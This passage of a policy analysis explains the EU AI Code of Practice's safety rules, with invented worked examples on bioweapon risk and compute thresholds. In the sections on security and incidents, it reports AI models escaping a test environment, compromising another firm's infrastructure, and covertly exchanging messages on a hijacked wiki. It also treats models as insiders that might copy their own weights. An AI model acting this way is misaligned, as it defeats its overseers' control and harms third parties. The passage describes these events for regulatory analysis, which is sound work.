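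The company must judge each risk separately and also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. The chapter does not explain how to combine the separate judgments into an overall one. Suppose a model falls just short of a worrying tier for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It would pass all four checks, but it would be odd to consider it as safe as a model that comes that close in only one area. It is also unclear how to add the chance of a deadly epidemic to the chance of a manipulated election.

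### Reducing the risks and judging again

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are appropriate for the model and how the company releases it. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and opening access gradually, starting with vetted users. The company may choose other methods.

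The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Attackers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse, or fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Appendix 3 requires the company to test for both. The more the company relies on a safeguard to justify release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. The company then repeats the assessment from the start with the safeguards in place.

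### An invented model and biological weapons

Larch is an invented model, and its numbers are illustrative. The company that built it has signed the Code and defined two tiers of biological risk in its Framework. Larch would reach the novice tier if it helped people with an undergraduate knowledge of biology make a known weapon. To measure this, the company chose a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. A model reaches the tier if it raises beginners' success rate on the task by at least 10 percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. The expert tier is for models that would help specialists design a new and much worse agent. Larch is far from reaching the expert tier, so the company meets the Code's requirement to define a tier that its model has not reached.

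According to Anterola and colleagues, the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe roughly the same kind of danger as the novice tier, but in words and without a common measurement.

The company recruits 200 beginners and gives half of them access to a version of Larch without safeguards. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 12 complete the task, compared with 19 of the 100 who also have Larch. The difference of 7 points is below the limit of 10. But with groups of this size, chance could easily shift the result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 17 points. As a safety margin, the company considers a model to have reached a tier unless the whole interval lies below the limit. Larch has therefore reached the novice tier.

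Next, the company estimates the harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one type of attack with a simple formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They divide a biological attack into six stages, all of which must succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that, without Larch, there are two serious attempts a year and each stage has a 32% chance of success. Each attempt then has about a 0.1% chance of success (0.32 to the sixth power). If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 20 deaths a year.

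Larch would mainly help with the stages that depend on information. The company's experts judge that, without safeguards, it would double the chance of success at two of the six stages, which would quadruple the overall chance to about 0.4%. They also expect it to encourage one more attempt a year. The expected harm becomes 3 × 0.004 × 10,000, or 120 deaths a year, of which Larch would add 100. The company set a limit of 10 in its Framework, so it can't release the model in this state under Measure 4.2.

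The company adds filters, trains Larch to refuse dangerous requests and hires outside evaluators with the skills of the attackers in its scenario. About 30% of the evaluators still get dangerous help. If real attackers did equally well, Larch would add about 30 deaths a year, which is still too many. The company then limits detailed answers about pathogens to vetted researchers and closes accounts that keep probing the filters. In the next round, 5% of the evaluators succeed, and the estimate falls to 5 deaths a year. The company concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model. It must tell the AI Office what would change this conclusion, such as a new jailbreak that defeats the filters.

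The company should count how many attackers its safeguards stop, not how many requests they block. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may stop far fewer than 95% of attackers. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk also depends on how the company releases the model. If it published Larch's weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the added harm could exceed the original 100 deaths.

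The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. If a successful attack would kill a million people instead of 10,000, the final estimate rises from 5 deaths a year to 500. No test of Larch could show which figure is right, because the death toll depends on the pathogen and on how well health services respond. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical limit for biological risk from this kind of model and found the evidence insufficient. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for the later physical stages, where the potential consequences are greatest. The Code would also have allowed Larch's company to call the risk "moderate" without giving numbers, which would have been easier but would have hidden the uncertainty.

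### Do companies grade themselves?

Larch's company chose the limit of 10 deaths a year. With a limit of 50, it could have released the model after the first set of safeguards. The Code lets companies choose their own limits, and a company racing a competitor has an obvious reason to choose the higher number. CSET warned that commercial interests could easily make companies less cautious when they decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one company's lax threshold pressures others to match it.

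CSET nevertheless saw an important safeguard in having companies define their tiers in advance, because they then can't adjust their tolerance when a release decision is near. This is probably too optimistic. Companies can update their Frameworks, and the chapter does not forbid them to relax a tier shortly before a launch. They would have to explain the change in a changelog that the AI Office would see, which makes a convenient change embarrassing and perhaps risky.

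The duty to justify the tiers is stronger, because a company must explain how using them "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It can't just announce a limit and show that the model is below it. When it releases a model, it must also give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting that model's risks. A tier that no plausible model could reach would be very hard to defend.

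How good the justification must be depends on three terms in the chapter's glossary, which sound similar but set different standards.

| Term | Meaning in the glossary | Where the chapter uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time | As one way of doing what is "appropriate" |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice | Frameworks, tests, risk modelling and risk estimates |
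| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative | Tiers, safety margins, scenarios and safeguards |

Best practice depends on what the companies themselves accept. In the statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. If all of them tested their models carelessly, careless testing could become best practice. The state of the art is a better standard because it includes the work of outside researchers. A company can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too. Article 55 also sets this standard for model testing, so companies that have not signed the Code must meet it as well.

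This standard can only do so much while the field is unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues found a "lack of stable scientific consensus" and safety practices that sometimes conflict with established risk management. When experts disagree about the best method, a company can often find a respectable method that suits its interests. The chairs seem to have anticipated this, because they asked the AI Office to keep publishing guidance on how to comply as the field develops.

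The tiers and the safety margin only have to be "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues soften the difference in the chapter's opening recitals, which explain that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. Even on the strictest reading, a company would still have to decide where to set its limit. Research can show that Larch would probably add 5 deaths a year and that a rival's estimate of 1 relied on a bad test, but not whether 5 is acceptable. That is a judgement about what a society should accept in return for a useful technology, and the people at risk have no part in making it.

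The objection that companies are "grading themselves" is about half right. They have much less freedom to measure their risks badly than that phrase suggests, and outside evaluators who test the model provide a further check. But the chapter does not require those evaluators to assess whether the company's limit on acceptable risk is reasonable. The company mostly judges that itself, subject to whatever the AI Office is willing to challenge. This is still an improvement on mid-2025, when CSET reported that hardly any company had defined an acceptable level of risk.

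The experts could have set common limits in the Code. For biological weapons, any limit would have been close to a guess. Limits for cyberattacks are easier to set, because researchers can watch a model attempt a whole attack in a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues propose that any model that completes a 32-step simulated attack even once, within a fixed computing budget, should need stronger safeguards. Two models from April 2026 would have met that threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The proposed threshold is only a minimum, so a company could still adopt a stricter one. No regulator can yet enforce such a minimum across companies, but Anterola and colleagues name the Code as one possible way to make one enforceable.

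## Security, reports to the regulator and serious incidents

Companies often rely on safeguards to justify releasing a model, but someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Commitment 6 of the Safety chapter addresses that danger. The remaining four commitments cover what a company must tell the AI Office and the public, who inside the company is responsible for the risks, and what happens after a serious incident.

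### Protecting the model from thieves

Commitment 6 requires each company to write a Security Goal, a statement that names the attackers it will defend against. Article 55 leaves that choice open, but under the Code the goal must at least include "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define these as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. This is one of the few places where the drafters gave numbers.

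The company must also plan for insiders and "other expected threat actors", considering what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The chapter does not expressly require defences against foreign intelligence services. A company whose model would be useful to a foreign military could hardly claim to expect no interest from one. But if it names a state as a threat, it must build defences to match, and their high cost gives it a reason to leave states out of its plan.

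Appendix 4 lists the objectives that a company's defences must achieve and at least one measure for each. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It may also phase in its defences as the model becomes more capable.

Some of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates. Others apply only to model weights that the company has not made public. The company must keep a registry of every device and location that holds a copy of these weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. It must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and restrict physical access to its data centres.

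The company must also review any software that can reach the weights, and check at least every six months who has permission to use it. One suggested defence is to limit how fast data can leave the system, which helps because weights are large. Copying a one-terabyte file takes less than two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives a security team time to notice.

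In the chapter's glossary, insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, senior managers and AI models. A model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage another model's training. The appendix's measures against insiders include background checks on staff, checks for tampering with training data, and isolated environments (sandboxes) for running models. The idea of a model as an insider became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

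Companies must also test their defences, for example by hiring people to try to break into their networks and buildings and by paying outsiders who report flaws. They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which they judge for themselves.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the chapter does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model that is weaker at most tasks might still know more virology than any downloadable one, and its theft would then matter a great deal. Under the chapter's recitals, companies should interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which would rule out the exemption in such a case, though a company could argue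 otherwise. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the law still requires "adequate" protection for every model in the top tier, though a weak model may need little protection to meet that standard.

### What the Model Report contains

Under Commitment 7, a company must write a Model Report on each new model and give it to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The company may redact the report only if national security laws require it. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail.

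The report describes the model, how the company trained it and how people are likely to use it, including to develop or test other models. It also sets out which principles the company intends the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which requests it should refuse. The company must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything.

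The most important part of the report is the company's justification for accepting the risks. The company must also explain how it reached that decision and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced it. So that the AI Office can check the justification, the report must contain all the test results that matter for understanding the risks and explain how testers scored the model and drew out its abilities. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. For Larch, the invented model in the example on biological weapons, the AI Office would see the company's estimates of 100 extra deaths a year without safeguards and 5 with them.

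For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of what testers gave the model and what it produced. These can expose problems that a score hides, such as a crash in the test software, but five samples will usually miss a rare fault. A fault that spoiled 5% of the attempts would show up in at least one of five random samples about 23% of the time, compared with about 67% for a fault that spoiled 20%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then provide a sufficiently large number.

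Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers also belong in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

The company also gives the AI Office an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and reports discoveries that could change the risks more widely. Examples include a new way to make models more capable, a technique that makes it easier to train a model across computers in different locations, and signs that a model's written reasoning is becoming harder for people to read. Without these reports, the AI Office could learn of such changes only if a company chose to publish them, possibly much later.

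The main weakness is that the AI Office has to rely on the company's word for much of the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by Uuk (2026), describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The random samples help the AI Office check test results, but the company draws them, and they don't cover tests it left out.

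### A release from notification to the first update

The deadlines are easier to follow with dates. Those below are invented, and Larch again serves as the example.

| Date | What Larch's company does | Deadline it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2027 | Learns that Larch's training will exceed 10^25 operations | None yet, but the Act's two-week period for notification begins |
| 20 September 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks |
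| 18 October 2027 | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release |
| 25 October 2027 | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 16 November 2027 | Releases Larch and delivers the Model Report | By release |
| 16 May 2028 | Delivers an updated Model Report | Six months |

Both conditions for the Framework apply, so a company that wants to release its model earlier has to finish the Framework earlier too. To release Larch on 25 October, the company would have had to confirm the Framework by 11 October.

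The company could also have delivered the Model Report up to 15 business days late, which would have moved the deadline to 7 December. A delay is allowed only if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for release and any wider changes in risk, but it need not include the full test results. The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks, while the public was already using the model.

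The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models. The company can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than a safe earlier one. An update is due sooner if new evidence, such as a better test that casts doubt on the original results, seriously weakens the company's case for release. If the company deliberately changes Larch in a way that undermines that case, for example by connecting it to laboratory software, the company must complete a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. It must send the AI Office any update within five business days of confirming it.

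### What the public sees

Most of this information does not have to be shared outside the AI Office. Companies send their Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Office must handle them under the Act's confidentiality rules.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
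|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text | A summary, where necessary |
| Model Report | The full text | A summary of results and safeguards, where necessary |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests, safeguards and key decisions | Available on request | Nothing required |
| Serious incident reports | Everything the company must report | Nothing required |

Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

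Both exceptions have good reasons. A precise description of a filter helps people get around it, and a full account of a biology test could show an attacker which steps the model is good at. Competitors could use details of a company's training methods. Companies might also tell the AI Office less if they expected everyone else to read their reports.

These reasons justify redacting a report much better than they justify withholding it. Larch's company set a limit of 10 extra deaths a year. Publishing that number would not help an attacker and would not help a competitor much, but it would let the people at risk see what the company had decided on their behalf. The same is true of how many outside evaluators tested the model and how long they had.

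How much a company must publish depends on the word "necessary", which the glossary does not define. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers find mistakes that a company and a small regulator both miss. A company could reply that nobody else needs the report because the AI Office already has the full version. That reading would leave Measure 10.2 with almost no effect, which is a good reason to doubt it. But the company decides first, so what the public learns depends a good deal on custom and on how much the company cares about its reputation.

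### Who answers for the risks inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities and describe them in its Framework. The chapter includes a model arrangement, and presumes that a company following it has met this part of the commitment:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
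- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or products.
- An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the whole system is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The purpose is to separate the people who gain from a launch from the people who check it. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. The chapter also requires the board and senior management to check that each of these people has enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that has to compete with the product teams for computing power may be unable to finish its tests.

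These rules raised enough questions that in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, the Commission published a report on how to interpret them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. According to its abstract, the four responsibilities are the part that most needs clarification, and the report offers a detailed checklist. The chapter itself does not give a chief risk officer a veto, so other executives may still decide that a model's risks are acceptable after the officer warns that it is too dangerous.

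So it is important that employees can go to the authorities. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Code leaves that protection intact. But a model can be dangerous without any breach, for example if the company followed a Framework that was too lax. The Code's wording on retaliation would cover an employee who reported such a danger with reasonable grounds for believing it existed. The forms of retaliation it mentions are dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace.

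The Code lists a promise not to retaliate as only one example of a healthy risk culture, so a company could rely on other examples, such as anonymous staff surveys, without making that promise. Employees can still use a whistleblower tool that the AI Office has launched, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Reporting serious incidents

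Commitment 9 replaces the Act's phrase "without undue delay" with deadlines, which depend on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

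The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

A company has five times as long to report a death as a power failure. One likely reason is that disruption can spread while the authorities wait for a report, whereas connecting a death to a model often takes time. Or the Code may simply have borrowed the Act's limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents with high-risk AI systems and added the five days for breaches.

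Some American states have chosen shorter periods. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But these laws use narrow definitions, so they may cover fewer incidents.

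The first report covers what a company can reasonably know early on: the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, and what the company has done or thinks the authorities should do. The company can leave gaps in this report if it records them. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. They also add related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

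The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, suggests adding a field that shows whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The firm compares the system to data breach reporting under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty. Under the Code, too, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report early, although it doesn't guarantee them immunity.

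### A theft from discovery to final report

Suppose that on Thursday 1 June 2028 a monitoring tool at Larch's company flags an unusually large transfer of data. The engineers assume a backup has gone wrong. On Monday 5 June they find that someone used a contractor's account, and suspect that person copied Larch's weights.

The five days start on Monday, when the company first reasonably suspects that the model has been stolen. The AI Office might well dispute that start date if the engineers had ignored obvious signs on Thursday. The first report is due by Saturday 10 June. The weekend seems to count, because this deadline is set in "days" while others in the chapter are set in "business days". The company files the report on Friday 9 June. It gives the approximate dates, names the contractor's account as the probable route, and says it does not yet know who the thief is.

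Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so it files on 7 July and 4 August. It must also reassess the risks and update its Model Report, because the thief's copy lacks the safeguards that justified Larch's release.

By 21 August, the company has closed the account, tightened access to its remaining copies, reassessed the risks and warned the authorities about what the stolen model can do. It declares the incident resolved. The final report, with the full analysis of the cause, is due 60 days later on 20 October, about 20 weeks after the first alert.

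Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related risks, so the theft of Larch can count as resolved while the thief still has it. The definition is practical, because a company can't be expected to send updates forever about a file it will never recover. But it also means that an incident can be "resolved" before its worst consequences occur. The company decides when an incident is resolved, and the chapter sets no limit on how long that may take.

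### Incidents that may go unreported

The company might not have had to report the theft. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of the listed harms, and a theft of weights need not cause any of them. The Code lists breaches as reportable, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore argue that a breach causing none of the listed harms is not a serious incident, even under the Code.

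Signatories probably must report cybersecurity breaches. The drafters would hardly have set a deadline for reporting them if they had meant to exclude most breaches, and the recitals tell companies to follow the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that its guidance isn't binding. They think the definition arguably would not cover the attack by OpenAI's models in July. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians concluded that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

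Near misses are a clearer gap. A company must take them into account when it reviews its Framework or updates a Model Report, but it has no separate duty to report one within days. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. Such cases may be the most useful for a regulator to hear about, because they reveal a problem before it harms anyone.

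A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. The Code requires it to look beyond its own systems, at sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers, and to tell customers and other companies how to report problems. Even then, a company may miss an incident. According to TNW, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant wiki and had been exchanging messages there for two months.

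The company then carries out its own investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, criticises the EU system for not requiring independent investigations or requiring developers to share lessons routinely. It recommends both, along with mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Code covers a model's whole life, so signatories may already have to report some of those internal incidents. Sharing lessons would be a larger change. If thieves reached Larch through a flaw in widely used software, the AI Office would know within days, but the Code would not require Larch's company to warn its rivals.

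## How the Commission's guidelines decide which models and companies are covered

The Safety chapter is meant only for companies that provide a model with systemic risk, and the Act's definitions leave plenty of room for argument about which companies those are. Most of the practical tests are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July after a month of public consultation. The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, but it bases its enforcement on them.

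### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, so it chose a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the top tier, and it can produce text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video.

The number comes indirectly from a recital of the Act, which suggests that models qualify if they have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, including its weights) and were trained on a lot of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, and seven of them had taken about 10^23 operations or more. Its consultation paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because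 the smaller models in its original sample came from universities and research nonprofits, and it did not consider those models typical of what the Act should cover.

The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do many different things well. In hard cases, classification therefore still depends on the Act's original test of what the model can do.

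### Counting operations towards 10^25

For the 10^23 test, a company counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. The count for the top tier generally includes all computing that contributes to the model's abilities.

| Use of computing power | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main training run) and later training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the company throws away | Yes |
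| Training existing weights that the company builds into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose abilities the company distils into this one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

One way to estimate the total starts from the design of the model:

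training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training needs for each token, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Running the token through the model takes about two, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more.

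Suppose a company trains Alder, an invented model with 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The rule is fairly accurate for models like this. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of about the same size, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

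The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of their peak speed, the same chips would need about 64 days to train Alder. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, because a company that reported 3.6 × 10^25 operations but had run those chips for six months would need to explain the difference.

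The European Commission offers the first formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters for these models. If Alder used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, and it would no longer be presumed to be in the top tier.

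Companies may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. This margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes results near the threshold uncertain. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 could be using 1.17 × 10^25, so it has to keep checking the total during training.

Some of the exclusions are odd. If Alder's company used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text and kept the best tenth, it would have to count the computation used to generate all 10 trillion, about 8 × 10^24 operations. If it put the text online for anyone to use, it apparently wouldn't have to count any of those operations. The Commission excludes such text because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, but that reason is much weaker when the developer generated the text itself.

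### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The two-week notification period can start before training does. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin, and the company's notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the company reached it. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run.

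A company that wants to contest the classification must present its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model will not match the most advanced models. The company should support this claim with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training data too. This claim is hard to support before training, because the model cannot yet be tested.

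A company can't avoid the top tier by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could use untested safeguards to get out of the duty to test them.

Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the company's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

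That argument gets stronger as the best models improve. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a model just above the 10^25 threshold soon falls far behind the leaders, and its provider has a good argument for leaving the top tier. The Act calls such cases exceptional, but they could become common if the threshold doesn't change.

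If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

### One model across its life

Companies often release new versions of their models, and treating each one as a new model would create a lot of paperwork. The European Commission therefore treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. The documentation and the duty to assess risks then cover the model's whole life. Later training also counts toward the model's total computation, so a model that starts at 8 × 10^24 operations could eventually enter the top tier.

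This reading benefits companies that released models before August 2025, because the guidelines apply the later deadline of August 2027 to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company could therefore release a much-improved version in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply, as long as it built the new version on the old pre-training run.

The guidelines are less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission mentions distillation as a reason why it is hard to say where one model ends, but does not explain when a distilled model is separate from its parent. If it is separate, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards its total. A company could then use enormous amounts of compute to train a parent model and release only a smaller one that stays below 10^25. The smaller model would not be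 subject to the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designated it.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It can do this through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a mobile app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model remotely. A website that only hosts someone else's model does not become its provider.

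The guidelines also cover some models that companies never release. A model is covered if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to choose among job applicants in Paris would probably be covered. The rule is less clear for models still in testing, and whether it covers them has since been disputed.

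A developer outside the EU may supply its model to another company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission normally considers the developer the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider instead. That company could then have all of a provider's duties for a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect. The rule does, however, prevent a model from entering the EU with nobody responsible for it.

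### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models to their own needs, and most of them could not carry out the assessments in the Safety chapter. The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

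A third of Alder's training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. By the same formula, a company would have to train all of Alder's parameters on more than 5 trillion new tokens to reach that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large, and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

Developers often keep their training figures secret. If the company modifying a model cannot be expected to know the original total and cannot estimate it either, a fallback applies:

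- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

With Alder, the fallback would lower the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion. The gap can be much wider for models outside the top tier. If the original training took 5 × 10^24 operations, the fallback limit is one-fiftieth of the normal one. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to ask developers how much compute they used for training, and developers who keep this secret can leave their customers with the lower limit.

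A company that crosses the line by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model mostly has to document its own changes and the data it used. If the original model is in the top tier, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change. It seems that modification can also push a smaller model into the top tier, because the count includes the computation used to train the existing weights. For example, if a company used 4 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold.

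The test works badly when someone removes a model's safeguards. Suppose someone trains Alder on 100 million tokens to stop it refusing dangerous requests. That takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a fifty-thousandth of the limit, but it could change the risk far more than training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. This makes it harder to argue that such a person is a provider anyway because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test mentions systemic risk.

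Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Commission's research centre. A regulator could compare how the original and modified models perform or how they answer the same questions, or it could use indirect measures such as compute and data. Comparing answers would catch the removal of safeguards much more reliably, but many small companies would have to run tests instead of just doing a multiplication, as they do now.

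### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models outside the top tier are exempt from the two documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the material used to train it.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. It cannot ban commercial use or require large companies to buy a separate licence. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

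The provider also must not make money from access to the model, though it may offer optional paid support. A provider loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own website and users have to pay or see advertisements. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it uses the data only for security.

A free licence does not exempt a provider from the duties on systemic risk. If Alder's company published the weights under a fully free licence, it would still have to meet all four duties in Article 55 and provide the documentation. This is the right choice for safety, because a provider cannot recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

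### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, although European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees such one-dimensional thresholds as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another.

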